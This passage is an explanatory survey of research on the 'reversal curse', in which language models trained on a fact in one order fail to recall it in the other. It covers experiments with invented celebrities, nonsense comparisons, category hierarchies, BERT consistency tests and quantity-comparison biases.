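# Why language models learn a relation in one direction but not its converse

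## What does it mean to know a relation in only one direction?

A language model is a computer system that predicts text, and chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on one. A model learns facts from its training text, and many of them connect two things, such as a composer and a piece of music, a mother and a son, or a larger animal and a smaller one. A sentence can state such a fact starting with either thing. "Uriah Hawthorne is the composer of *Abyssal Melodies*" and "The composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne" give the same information, and a person who has learned one of them would normally expect to answer questions that start from either name, but language models often cannot. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) trained models on invented facts like this one and found that learning a fact in one order does not by itself enable a model to produce it in the other. Their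 paper, *The Reversal Curse*, gave the failure its name.

### Relations and their converses

A binary relation holds between two things taken in a certain order. Its converse is the relation that states the same fact with the two things swapped. In the notation of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Relations* (2016), the converse of a relation R is the relation R* that x bears to y whenever y bears R to x. "After" is the converse of "before", and "below" of "above". The two never come apart. If the First World War came before the Second, then the Second came after the First, and no further evidence about either war could matter. (The word has another use in logic, where the converse of "if it rained, the street is wet" is "if the street is wet, it rained". That one does not follow. The converse of a relation always does.)

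A symmetric relation is its own converse. If Ann is the spouse of Ben, Ben is the spouse of Ann. An ordering, such as "larger than" or "before", arranges things along a scale. It never holds both ways between the same two things, and it carries over from one pair to the next. If a horse is larger than a dog and a dog is larger than a mouse, the horse is larger than the mouse. The converse of an ordering puts the same things in reverse order. "Parent of" also has a direction, but it doesn't arrange things along a scale, because the parent of a parent is a grandparent.

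When a relation holds, so does its converse, whether or not the relation is reciprocated. Love may be unrequited, to take an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, but whenever Ann loves Ben, Ben is loved by Ann, even if he does not love her.

These differences affect which questions a test can include. "Who directed this film?" normally has one answer, but "What is smaller than a horse?" has thousands, and a parent may have several children. An unexpected reply to a question about a converse is therefore not always wrong.

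### What a reversal changes

Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025), in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, trained models on a hundred comparisons such as "femp are more dangerous than glon". They used nonsense words so that models could not have learned the answers from earlier training text. The source is the entity that the training statement mentions first, here femp, and the target is the one it mentions second, glon. These labels stay fixed, so femp is still the source in a sentence that puts it last. Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) follow the same convention in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*. The answer to a forward question is the target, and the answer to a reverse question is the source.

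"Reversing" the sentence can mean changing which entity comes first, which relation word joins them, or which entity a question asks for.

| Statement | First entity | Relation word | If the training statement is true | Forward question (answer: glon) | Reverse question (answer: femp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Femp are more dangerous than glon | source | more | the training statement itself | Femp are more dangerous than what? | What is more dangerous than glon? |
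| Glon are less dangerous than femp | target | less | true, logically equivalent | What is less dangerous than femp? | Glon are less dangerous than what? |
| Glon are more dangerous than femp | target | more | false | none | none |
| Femp are less dangerous than glon | source | less | false | none | none |

Swapping only the entities or only the relation word makes the statement false, but swapping both restates the original fact. A reader who understands "more" and "less" can answer all four questions in the table from the one training statement. In both reverse questions, however, glon is given and femp is the answer, whichever relation word is used.

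Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Reversal Curse in Large Language Models via Semantic-aware Permutation Training*, tested the effects of order and wording separately. They trained four copies of a small model, LLaMA-7B, on 1,513 pairs of real celebrities and their parents. Each copy was trained on one sentence format, with either the child or the parent first and either "father/mother" or "child" as the relation word. The copy trained on "A's father is B" answered "Whose child is A?" correctly 92% of the time, although its training sentences had used only "father" and "mother". It answered "Who is B's child?", which also reverses the order of the names, correctly only 6% of the time. Reversing the order therefore did far more harm than changing the relation word. Wording did some harm in one case, when the copy trained on "A is B's child" was asked to name A's father or mother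 and its accuracy fell to 79%. Guo and colleagues attribute this drop to the word "child" not revealing which parent B is.

In Lampinen and colleagues' test with femp and glon, the model is given both entities and chooses between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp", which differ only in the relation word. The test therefore fits neither question column, and a model could fail it even if it had no difficulty finding femp.

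### How a model learns a sentence

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A model takes the tokens so far and assigns a probability to every token that might come next, as Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, explain. To write, it picks a token, adds it to the text and predicts again. The usual term for models that write this way is autoregressive, and the training that produces them is next-token prediction. The probability of a whole text is then a product of single steps, where the upright bar means "given":

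P(t₁, …, tₙ) = P(t₁) × P(t₂ | t₁) × … × P(tₙ | t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

Every token takes one turn as the thing to predict, and only the tokens to its left ever stand behind the bar.

Training sets the model's weights, the numbers (billions of them in a large model) that determine its predictions. At each position in a training text, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. The loss, a measure of error, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually comes next; Jurafsky and Martin derive it in their chapter *Large Language Models*. If the correct token is "glon", the loss is about 4.6 when the model gives it a probability of 1% and about 0.1 when the probability is 90%. Gradient descent calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would reduce the loss, then adjusts each weight a little in that direction. In pretraining, developers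 repeat this over trillions of tokens. They can later continue training on a smaller set of new text, which is called fine-tuning. Most experiments on converses use fine-tuning to teach a model an invented fact.

Lampinen and colleagues opened their sentences with short phrases such as "Did you know that". A gradient step on "Did you know that femp are more dangerous than glon" raises the probability of "femp" after "Did you know that" and of "glon" after "Did you know that femp are more dangerous than". The sentence never requires the model to predict "femp" from text that already contains "glon".

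Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers), called a representation, and revises it through a stack of layers. The stack usually has 12 to 96 layers or more (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025, *Speech and Language Processing*). Two kinds of component revise the vector.

Attention heads carry information between positions. A head at the word "than" scores each earlier position for relevance, then adds a weighted mixture of information from those positions to the representation at "than". It has no access to later positions. Feed-forward layers work on one position at a time. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) describes a common view of them as a memory of keys and values. In this view, each unit responds to some pattern in the representation (its key) by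 adding a fixed vector (its value). After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into probabilities for the next token.

Together, these parts suggest a simplified picture of recall. After "femp are more dangerous than", attention heads bring information about femp and danger to the last position. Feed-forward units respond to that combination by adding vectors that raise the probability of "glon". A model can have these units without having others that respond to glon and raise the probability of "femp".

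### In the weights and in the prompt

A model can draw on a fact from its weights or from its prompt. Knowledge in the weights was learned in training and persists when the training text is no longer there. Information in the prompt is part of the text the model is currently processing, and using it changes no weights. Suppose the prompt contains "femp are more dangerous than glon", followed by a question about what glon are less dangerous than. Both names come before the answer, so attention heads can retrieve either one.

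Models do far better in this second situation. When Lampinen and colleagues put all the invented celebrities from Berglund and colleagues in the prompt, the model got nearly every reversal right. After fine-tuning on the forward sentences alone, it got almost none. The prompt's advantage was smaller on the nonsense comparisons. So a model can infer a reversed sentence from the original in its prompt, yet fail to produce it after training only on the original.

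### Three measures of knowing a converse

The most demanding measure is recall, which tests whether the model produces the source when asked the reverse question. Berglund and colleagues counted a reply as correct only if it matched the expected answer exactly. Reversal accuracy is the share of reverse questions that a model answers correctly when its training data gave the facts only in the forward order.

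Training might make the correct name more probable, but not enough for the model to give it as an answer. Berglund and colleagues therefore also compared the probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the same data. This comparison could detect a rise from one in a million to one in ten thousand, which would leave the model's reply unchanged. They acknowledge that the comparison is limited because models learn to predict what people would write rather than what is true, so a model could in principle have drawn the inference and still give the sentence a low probability.

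Recognition requires less than recall because the model only has to pick the source from a list. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) gave models four options, so guessing would succeed a quarter of the time. The models did worse on reverse questions than on forward ones when they had to recall the answer, but no worse when they only had to recognise it. However, the list of options also puts the source in the prompt, so a model could check each candidate in the forward direction without having to retrieve the source from the target.

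The wrong options also affect the score. Lampinen and colleagues tested the correct celebrity against three others, and their fine-tuned model scored near zero, far below chance, because it always favored names that had been in the target position during training, whatever the question. Such a low score reflects a bias learned in fine-tuning as much as a missing fact.

Calderon and colleagues distinguish between encoding a fact and knowing it. A model "encodes" a fact if it can complete the statement in a setting similar to the original. It "knows" the fact only if it answers each of four questions, two forward and two reverse, correctly more than half the time. By that standard, a model that has a relation in only one direction has encoded the fact but does not know it. This is a strict use of "know", since many people would fail the test for a name on the tip of their tongue.

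### Three candidate explanations

One explanation is that the training text favors one order. Berglund and colleagues suspected that text about celebrities and their parents mostly puts the celebrity first, so a model gets little practice in the other order. A second explanation is the training method. According to *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026), next-token prediction on "A is B" directly strengthens the prediction of B from A but not that of A from B. The third is that the network may store a fact so that it can be retrieved only from A, as in the simplified model of *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026), where forward-only training leaves the weights needed for a reverse answer at exactly zero.

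## What happens when a model is taught a fact in one order?

Outsiders rarely know which sentences a commercial model was trained on, so its failure to name a real composer is hard to interpret. The training text may have stated the fact in one order, in both, or not at all. Researchers avoid this problem by inventing facts, training a model on them in one order, and asking about them in the other.

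### Invented celebrities

Berglund and colleagues ran the best-known experiment of this kind in 2023 on OpenAI's GPT-3 models. They had GPT-4 write names and descriptions for fictitious celebrities, then paired the names and descriptions at random. Thirty celebrities always appeared name first, like Daphne Barrington, the director of "A Journey Through Time". Another thirty always appeared description first, like Uriah Hawthorne. Each fact came in 30 paraphrases that kept the original order, which made 900 one-sentence documents per group. A further thirty celebrities appeared in both orders, in separate documents, so that the model could pick up the pattern that a fact stated one way is often stated the other way too. The researchers never tested the model on this last group.

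The test used ten new wordings for each fact. The largest GPT-3, with 175 billion weights, gave these results:

| Order in training | Forward questions correct | Reverse questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| Name first | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description first | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50.0% partly reflects exact-match scoring, since a long description is harder to reproduce word for word than a name. The zero for name-first facts is below the 3.3% expected from guessing at random among those thirty celebrities, probably because the model is biased towards names it learned as targets, which here are the names of the description-first celebrities.

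A model can score zero and still have learned something, so the probabilities matter more here than the accuracy. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned four sizes of GPT-3, three times each, and compared the average log-probability of the correct name, given the description, with that of a randomly chosen wrong name. In one run of the largest model, the correct name averaged −10.47 (about one chance in 35,000) and the wrong name −10.28 (about one in 29,000). None of the twelve runs showed a statistically significant difference. These tests could have missed a modest gain, because they used only thirty facts, and in one run even a 2.5-fold difference was not significant. But a hidden gain is unlikely, because the wrong name was slightly more probable in eleven of the twelve runs.

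### Instructions, and remedies that failed

The same group tested whether the failure extends from descriptions of people to instructions. They built 1,100 pairs of questions and answers, such as a question about a favorite childhood book and the answer "Charlotte's Web". They then wrote instructions telling the model to answer each question with its paired answer, putting the question first in one training set and the answer first in the other. For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also contained a worked example, with the question followed by its answer. They then tested whether the model would follow the instructions for the remaining 100.

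Meta's Llama-1 models with 7, 13 and 30 billion weights gave the instructed answer more than 80% of the time when the instruction had put the question first. When it had put the answer first, they did so less than 7% of the time, and a thousand demonstrations of the instruction being obeyed made no difference. Accuracy in this order fluctuated during training but never settled at a higher level. Berglund and colleagues attribute the few successes to chance, since an answer learned for one question sometimes fits a related one.

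They also varied the celebrity experiment in most of the ways an engineer would think of:

- They tried 20 combinations of training settings on the smallest GPT-3 and 12 on Llama-7B. Reversal accuracy stayed near zero throughout.
- They enlarged the data to 40,000 documents, with 100 facts per group and 100 paraphrases of each. The small GPT-3 trained on this set answered 99.9% of forward questions about description-first celebrities and no reverse questions at all.
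- They replaced ordinary fine-tuning with prompt tuning, which leaves the weights alone and learns a short run of artificial input vectors instead. After training on a single fact in 30 wordings, Llama-7B predicted the reversed half of the fact no better from the right cue than from an unrelated one.

The paraphrases and the both-order celebrities were meant to help the models generalize, but they didn't, and larger models did no better than small ones. The paper concludes that "Nothing helps", though it concedes that a set-up nobody has tried might still work. The basic finding has held for newer models. When Coda-Forno and colleagues trained Gemma-3 4B, a Google model from 2025, by next-token prediction on the same kind of celebrity facts, its reversal accuracy was near zero even though it had seen other celebrities in both orders. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language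 Models via Identity Bridge* reports at least one partial exception, a model with a billion weights that reached a 50% success rate after a change to its training data recipe.

### Models trained from scratch

Fine-tuning adds a few facts to a model that has already done most of its learning. The failure might therefore come from late, shallow training, and facts learned from the start might behave differently. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) tested this in *Physics of Language Models*, at almost the same time as Berglund and colleagues' work, by training models from scratch on the biographies of 100,000 invented people.

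Each biography had six sentences, which gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and city of employment. For example, Anya Briar Forger was born on October 2, 1996, studied communications at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and worked for Meta Platforms. The person's name always came before the attributes.

Allen-Zhu and Li then trained the models to answer reverse questions, which gave some of a person's attributes and asked for the name. They used questions and answers about half of the people for training and tested the models on the other 50,000, whose biographies had also been in the training data. The task had ten versions. The hardest gave only a birth date, which several people might share, and asked for a full name. The easiest gave all six attributes and asked only for a first name.

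Accuracy on reverse questions was near zero even on the easiest version. The models had still learned the facts, because when the training data included five differently worded biographies of each person, with the sentences shuffled, a model could answer more than 96% of forward questions about people it had not practised on. The same data did not improve accuracy on reverse questions, and neither did mixing the practice questions into training from the beginning or repeating the full name in every sentence. Allen-Zhu and Li also tried up to five million people, models about five times larger and three network designs, with almost identical results.

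This is in some ways a stronger result than the one from GPT-3. The practice questions put the attributes before the name, so the models were trained on the reversed facts for half of the people and could easily memorise those answers. Yet these 50,000 examples of reverse questions with correct answers did not help the models answer reverse questions about the other half.

Accuracy rose only in versions of the biographies where the name first appeared in the second or third sentence, or at the very end, after all the attributes. But as Allen-Zhu and Li point out, a question that gives the attributes and asks for the name is then a forward question, so the improvement does not show that the model can recall facts in reverse. They concluded that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period". That is too broad for what they tested, which was ordinary left-to-right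 training on text that states each fact in one order. The 50% success rate from a changed data recipe is a reason to limit the claim to those conditions.

### The same facts in the prompt

Lampinen and colleagues gave Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model, the same celebrity data through fine-tuning and in the prompt. The model performed near chance before any training on the data, so the celebrities were new to it. It failed to reverse the facts after fine-tuning but reversed them almost perfectly when they were in the prompt. This counts against the idea that these models have never learned that "A is B" and "B is A" are the same fact.

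Berglund and colleagues had found the same thing on a smaller scale. They gave GPT-3 a prompt containing a single statement and three worked examples of reversal, and asked it to reverse the statement. Even the smallest version, with 350 million weights, was right at least 96% of the time.

So the model already has the rule. If it could not infer that the director of "A Journey Through Time" and Daphne Barrington are the same person, it would also fail when the sentence was in its prompt. Its success there also shows that the questions were clear enough and that the training sentences contained all the information needed to answer them.

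Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures*, reached a similar conclusion without using the prompt. They trained small models from scratch on text about invented families. For most families, the text included both "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A". For others, it included only the first sentence. When asked about these families, the best models still named B as the son of A more than 95% of the time. They had learned how "father" and "son" are related and could apply that relationship to a fact in their weights. Accuracy dropped substantially when the question also reversed the order of the names, giving B and asking for A.

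A model that answers correctly when the facts are in its prompt may not be inferring the converse, though. The name and the description appear side by side, so the model can find the description and copy the name next to it. Performance from the prompt fell considerably when Lampinen and colleagues replaced the celebrities' names with nonsense words. They suspect that models make poorer use of a long prompt full of unfamiliar words.

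A third condition in their study avoids part of this problem. They asked a language model to write out what followed from each training sentence, including its reversal, and added the results to the fine-tuning data. The fine-tuned model then did about as well as the one with the facts in its prompt. A model could write the reversals when it was given the original sentences, and Gemini could learn the reversals once they were written out, but ordinary fine-tuning has no step that works them out.

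*Latent learning* (2025) treats this as one case of a wider weakness in latent learning, a term from psychology for learning something that is of no use for the present task but may be useful for a later one. When a model is learning to predict a description from a name, being able to predict the name from the description doesn't help it. The paper tests a remedy that adds a memory of past training examples and an idealised search that always fetches the relevant ones. With those examples in its prompt, the system generalised better on many tests of this kind.

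These results don't show whether the model never stored the converse or stored it but can't retrieve it when asked an open question. A test that shows the model the possible answers might distinguish between these explanations.

### When the options are in view

Lin, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Delving into the Reversal Curse*, fine-tuned six chat models of 7 to 13 billion weights, each on a mixture of the name-first and description-first celebrities. They then asked about each fact both as an open question and with four options listed in the prompt, where guessing would score 25%. The ranges below run from the worst model to the best.

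| Order in training | Question | Open | Four options listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | forward (which description?) | 91.5–97.4% | 65.3–74.7% |
| Name first | reverse (which name?) | 0.3–3.9% | 64.8–78.3% |
| Description first | forward (which name?) | 84.6–94.2% | 22.3–31.4% |
| Description first | reverse (which description?) | 4.9–11.1% | 24.2–28.2% |

On the open questions, the models again did poorly in the reverse direction. Lin and colleagues scored these answers by how many words of the right answer they contained, which may be why the wrong descriptions in the last row earned some credit. The last column shows a different pattern when the models chose answers from a list. For facts learned name first, they picked the right name about as often as the right description, so they did about as well in the reverse direction. For facts learned description first, the same models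 scored close to chance in both directions. They could name Uriah Hawthorne unaided when asked who composed "Abyssal Melodies", but chose somebody else when his name was on the list.

To find out why, Lin and colleagues asked four of the models to write down the most relevant fact they could recall before choosing an answer. The models nearly always started from a name. One of them, which had learned about Hawthorne with the description before the name, wrongly wrote that Xavier Pendleton was the composer of "Abyssal Melodies" and chose Pendleton, another name on the list. The original models did the same before fine-tuning. When tested on 149 real celebrities, they began the recalled fact with a name more than 90% of the time, although the researchers had checked that they could name every one of these people from the description alone. Measurements inside two of the models also showed that,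 in the middle and later layers, names in the prompt influenced the chosen option more than descriptions did.

This would explain the results in the table. If the model checks each listed name in turn, it can answer a reverse question about a fact learned name first by answering four forward questions. For a fact learned description first, starting from a name requires recall in the untrained direction, which fails. When the model had to write down a fact before answering, its accuracy on reverse questions about name-first celebrities fell from 65–72% to 33–60%, probably because starting a sentence with one name commits the model to that name before it has compared the others.

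Lin and colleagues interpret the success with listed options more generously, as a counterexample to the claim that models cannot understand that A and B are equivalent. They see the reversal curse as mainly a problem of recalling backwards. Calderon and colleagues read their own multiple-choice results in much the same way. Calling the success a counterexample is fair and agrees with the evidence from the prompt. But if the model succeeds by recalling forward from each name, its success is not evidence that the weights link the description back to the name. An even simpler explanation would be that the model picks whichever name appeared near the description in training. Lin and colleagues answer that names and descriptions appeared together just as often in the description-first sentences, where the models did no better than guessing.

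The difference in format also explains an apparent conflict with Gemini's near-zero score. Lampinen and colleagues also compared four names, but they measured how probable each one was as a continuation, without listing the names in the prompt. Gemini therefore couldn't start from a given name and recall the fact in the order it was taught.

The pattern held in two models with 70 billion weights, which scored 24–27% on multiple-choice questions about facts taught with the description first. It also held for invented novels, where models could use a fact in multiple choice only if training had put the title before the plot. Lin and colleagues still found the pattern when they gave the celebrities names as long as their descriptions, so it isn't caused by names being shorter. They suspect it comes from ordinary text. In a sample of English Wikipedia, 76.9% of the valid sentences containing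 a person's name had a name as their grammatical subject.

When Lin and colleagues extended training from 3 passes through the data to 20, accuracy on description-first facts stayed near 25%. When they added multiple-choice questions and answers about other celebrities to the training data, the models improved only on those celebrities. They also trained two models to fill in hidden words using the text on both sides. This raised accuracy on open reverse questions about name-first celebrities to around 90%, but the two models scored only 24–33% on multiple-choice questions about people they had learned description first.

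## Do models learn "larger than" without "smaller than"?

In the experiments with invented celebrities, a model that could not get from the description to the name had no other way to find the answer. With comparisons, a model often does have another way. If it has learned separately what horses weigh and what dogs weigh, it can tell that dogs are smaller than horses, even if its training text never compared the two. A correct answer about familiar animals is therefore weak evidence that the model has derived "smaller than" from "larger than". Better evidence comes from things the model knows only from the comparison, such as femp and glon.

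### Invented comparisons in the weights

Lampinen and colleagues built their hundred statements from 28 comparison words, including "brighter" and "heavier". Each statement appeared in ten training examples with different opening phrases, but the two names always came in the same order. After fine-tuning Gemini 1.5 Flash on these examples, they had it choose between "glon are less dangerous than femp" and "glon are more dangerous than femp". As with the celebrities, they compared the probabilities of the options without listing them in the prompt. Guessing would score 50%.

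The model scored close to that before any training. Fine-tuning on the hundred statements gave worse results than putting them all in the prompt. The true gap may be larger than measured, because only fine-tuning gives the model practice with the nonsense words.

Augmented training, which adds inferences written by a language model to the training data, helped most. The instructions for writing these inferences included an example of inferring "zax are shorter than trillips" from "trillips are taller than zax", so the new data could state the converses directly.

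A model might do poorly on the forced choice because it lacks the converse or because it prefers the more familiar comparison word. It assigns a probability to "less" or "more" before it reaches "femp". Knowledge of the converse could make "less" more probable after "glon are", or "femp" more probable after "glon are less dangerous than", but the model practises neither prediction when it trains on "femp are more dangerous than glon". That sentence only makes the word "more" more familiar, and "more" belongs to the wrong option.

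Coda-Forno and colleagues avoided this ambiguity by having models complete the reversed statement with the missing name. After next-token training, accuracy was near zero, even though the training data included reversed versions of 40% of the statements. After masked training, in which a model restores hidden words, accuracy reached 60% in one model. A model can therefore learn an isolated comparison in one direction only, as it can with a fact about a celebrity.

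### When related facts lead to the same answer

Most facts in ordinary text are less isolated than the one about femp. To test a more connected body of knowledge, Lampinen and colleagues built a hierarchy of 110 categories of animals and objects. Each category had one to six properties of its own and inherited those of the categories above it. The structure came from the real world, but the researchers replaced all the nouns, adjectives and verbs with nonsense words. Dogs became "gruds", mammals became "abmes" and "warm-blooded" became "rony".

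The model trained on 2,200 short documents, most written loosely in the style of Wikipedia. One test checked whether the model preferred the correct reversal of a statement to false alternatives. For example, the correct reversal of "gruds are a type of abmes" is "abmes include gruds". The researchers made the alternatives difficult by using words that had the same relation to something else in the hierarchy.

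This time, fine-tuning alone scored above chance on reversals, in contrast to the near-zero scores on celebrities. Prompting and augmented training still did substantially better. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that other sentences in the training data supported the reversed conclusion. Suppose the data include "birds include eagles" but never "eagles are a type of bird". If they also include "eagles have wings", and wings appear with birds elsewhere in the text, a model can get from eagles to wings and from wings to birds. The model has been trained on both steps in the direction it needs. The conclusion doesn't follow logically, since bats have wings too, but it will usually be right.

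*Latent learning* describes a general pattern in which models apply what they have learned only when the current task cues it, explicitly or by association. The word "eagles" is a poor cue for a sentence in which the model had to predict "eagles", but it is a good cue for "wings", which can in turn cue the sentence. The hundred separate comparisons provide no such intermediate word between glon and femp.

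Another test fits this explanation. For some categories, the training documents gave only the name of the parent category, which left the model few other cues. Inferences about these categories remained very hard. But prompting barely improved them, so they may have been hard for some other reason. A more direct test would delete the supporting sentences about wings and check whether the reversals then failed.

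There is independent evidence that models mix association with category membership. In *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models*, Rodriguez, Mueller and Misra (2024) gave four chat models, with 2 to 9 billion weights, prompts such as "Given that birds are daxable, is it true that robins are daxable?" The prompt supplied the invented property, but the fact that robins are birds had to come from the models' weights. The models answered correctly for 79–90% of pairs, but they also leaned more towards "yes" when the two things were similar, whether or not one was a kind of the other.

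Rodriguez and colleagues then looked inside the models for the activity that carries the category relation and transplanted it from one prompt to another. With similarity scores based on human judgments, the transplant produced the expected answer 80–85% of the time on a balanced set of pairs, but 63–67% of the time on pairs where similarity and category membership pointed in opposite directions. Similarity and category membership are evidently entangled in these models. This matters for converses because similarity has no direction. It can indicate that robins and birds belong together, but not which is a kind of the other.

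### "Smaller" and "larger" in BERT and RoBERTa

Even before the reversal curse was described, researchers doubted whether models learn "smaller" and "larger" as converses. Kassner, Krojer and Schütze (2020), in *Are Pretrained Language Models Symbolic Reasoners Over Knowledge?*, tested BERT and RoBERTa, two early models trained to predict hidden words from the text on both sides. They hid the comparison word in sentences such as "Jupiter is larger than Mercury", recorded whether "smaller" or "larger" was more probable, and compared the answers before and after swapping the names. For other relations, they hid the second entity instead. The table gives the result for whichever model was more consistent.

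| Relation | Consistent predictions | Inconsistent predictions |
|---|---|---|
| Shares borders with | 152 | 2 |
| Is the capital of / has as its capital | 59 | 1 |
| Is the opposite of | 179 | 71 |
| Is smaller/larger than (countries) | 54 | 99 |
| Is smaller/larger than (planets) | 9 | 36 |

A model that chose between "smaller" and "larger" at random would be consistent about half the time, but these models were consistent only 35% of the time for countries and 20% for planets. Ignorance of the sizes alone would not push consistency so far below half, so the models must often have filled in the same word whichever name came first. In examples from Kassner and colleagues, Brazil is smaller than Russia and Russia is smaller than Brazil, and the sun is bigger than the earth and the earth is bigger than the sun. This bias towards a word is a different failure from the one Berglund and colleagues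 later found, because both names were visible in every sentence and the models had no name to recall. Even the consistent predictions were often wrong, with only 23 of the 54 about countries correct.

Kassner and colleagues attribute the contrast with capitals and borders to the training text. An encyclopedia article about a country gives its capital and its neighbors, but it doesn't list all the countries that are smaller. Google returned 54,800 hits for "jakarta is the capital of indonesia" and 1,290 for "indonesia's capital is jakarta". A model could memorize both sentences and appear to have inferred one from the other. Neither the high scores in the first two rows nor the low scores for planets are therefore good evidence of whether a model can infer the converse. The researchers drew the same conclusion and turned to invented facts, which let them control what was in the training text.

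They trained BERT from scratch on artificial names and relations, some of which came in converse pairs. The training data included both directions of most facts in these pairs. For the rest, BERT saw one direction and had to infer the other, which it did with 87% precision. Judged by that number alone, BERT would seem to have learned the rule.

But the model also made many false predictions. Given the equivalent of "femp are more dangerous than glon", it might predict the true converse, but also "glon are more dangerous than femp" and "femp are less dangerous than glon". When Kassner and colleagues added training facts that counted against such swaps, precision on the true converses fell to 17%. BERT had largely learned that two names go together, and little about their order. The training data were tiny and contained only bare facts, so models trained on ordinary text might do better.

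Related facts helped in these experiments too. Given the equivalent of "leopards are faster than sheep" and "sheep are faster than snails", BERT almost never inferred that leopards are faster than snails, with a precision of 0.01%. When the researchers sorted the names into groups of ten whose members all had the same relations, much as all planes are faster than all cars, precision peaked at 76%.

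### Direction in the representations

If models learn association more easily than direction, the vectors they use for words might reflect this. In *Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models*, Cao, Yamada and colleagues (2026) examined three language models with 395 million to 8 billion weights. They trained a probe, a simple classifier, to identify the relation between two nouns using only the vectors each model produced for them in ordinary sentences. The possible answers included "kind of" relations (a robin is a kind of bird), part–whole relations, synonyms, opposites and no relation.

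For each relation R, the probe learns a matrix M and uses it to score a pair of vectors w and v:

score of R for (w, v) = wᵀ M v

The matrix M turns w into a new vector, and the score is high when that vector points the same way as v. The probe predicts the relation with the highest score. Since M can treat the first and second positions differently, the probe can predict different relations for "robin, bird" and "bird, robin".

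The directionality score makes use of this. With R* for the converse of R, it is

D(R) = the share of pairs (w, v) standing in R for which the probe predicts R for (w, v) and R* for (v, w)

A pair counts only if both predictions are right. For robin and bird, the probe has to output "is a kind of" in one order and "includes" in the other. Cao and colleagues kept the test words out of the probe's training data and subtracted the score of a probe trained on random vectors.

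The best score was 0.18 out of 1, by Llama-3.1-8B on "kind of" relations, and scores on part–whole relations were no higher than 0.07. The other two models, which learned by restoring hidden words, scored between 0.04 and 0.13 on "kind of" relations. All three were better at separating unrelated pairs from related ones than at identifying specific relations, which again suggests that association is easier to learn than a specific relation.

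The low directionality scores exaggerate the problem somewhat, because a probe that misses the relation altogether also fails the direction test, and even for Llama the probe often missed it. The method is also limited to patterns that a simple formula can detect. Most importantly, the two nouns came from separate sentences, and the researchers never asked the model how they were related. A model may work out that robins are birds when a question requires it, without storing the answer in its vector for "robin". The result counts against the idea that every word vector already encodes the word's broader and narrower terms, but it doesn't show that a model would answer questions about them incorrectly. Cao and colleagues make no claim about how well these models would perform on tasks that use such relations.

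### Comparisons read from the prompt

A model can get a comparison wrong even when the prompt gives all the facts and it has nothing to retrieve from its weights. *More or Less Wrong* (Shafiei, Saffari and Moosavi, 2025) uses 300 short scenarios about two people, each with figures for something like money or time spent. The model must say whether the second person's total is more than, less than or equal to the first's. Each scenario appears in 14 prompts, some neutral and others containing "more", "less" or "equal". Some of these prompts use the word in a direct question, such as whether a person spent more, while others use it in a remark that the person often spends more.

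Shafiei and colleagues calculated a separate error rate for each answer to see which way the errors went. The rate for "more" is how often a model answered "more" when that was wrong. With neutral prompts and one-word answers, it ranged from 26% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 93% for the smallest model, Qwen2.5-3B. Adding "more" to the prompt raised it further for most models. Adding "less" raised the rate of wrong "less" answers, and adding "equal" raised the rate of wrong "equal" answers from almost nothing to as much as 94%. The larger models were generally less affected, although they too shifted towards answering "equal".

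The prompt's wording biased these models towards whichever comparison word it contained. A model that lacked the converse of "more" would instead do well on questions phrased one way and badly on those phrased the other way. The errors with "equal" are especially strong evidence of a wording bias, because "equal to" is its own converse, so a missing converse can't explain them. The same bias could lead a model to answer yes to two contradictory comparisons, which would look like a failure to understand the converse.

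Sasaki, Kamoda and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics*, found another source of error. They asked models with 4 to 32 billion weights questions such as "Which is larger, 110 cm or 1.2 m?" Accuracy was high when the quantities were far apart and fell sharply as they approached equality. A model that converted both lengths to the same unit would not have this problem, because the size of the gap doesn't affect which number is larger.

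The researchers measured how close two quantities are by the difference between their logarithms, which splits into a part for the numbers and a part for the units:

margin = (log 110 − log 1.2) + (log 0.01 − log 1) ≈ 1.96 − 2 = −0.04

The negative sign means the second quantity is larger. 110 cm has the larger number, 1.2 m has the larger unit, and these two differences almost cancel. Sasaki and colleagues tested whether models calculate this margin or rely on something cruder. For metric lengths in Qwen3-4B, the exact margin accounted for 69% of the variation in the model's preferences overall, but only 2% when the quantities were within a factor of about 1.6 of each other. A formula that used only which number was larger and which unit was larger accounted for 82% overall and 76% for the close pairs. The researchers could also shift the model's answers by altering the internal activity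 that tracked these two differences.

The models had trouble with close comparisons whether the question asked for the larger quantity or the smaller one, because the sizes were hard to judge. A missing converse would not produce this pattern. Questions about the larger quantity tended to get more correct answers, though not in every system of units. Accuracy scores alone can't show whether a model ever names the same quantity as both the larger and the smaller, which would be the clearest sign that it fails to treat the two words as converses.

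In Shafiei and colleagues' tests, writing out the reasoning before answering reduced the influence of the words "more" and "less" on models' answers, though less reliably when the reasoning had to follow a fixed format. In the examples that Sasaki and colleagues examined, a version of Qwen3-4B trained to think before answering often converted the units explicitly. When one quantity was far larger than the other, it sometimes noted the difference without converting.

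## Do models know what comes next but not what came before?

"Before" and "after" can refer to the order of events in time or the order of lines in a memorised text, such as a national anthem, and the two require different abilities. A model can put two events in order by comparing their dates or by reading a passage that mentions both. To recall the line that precedes another, it has to go from the later text to the earlier text, as in the experiments with invented celebrities.

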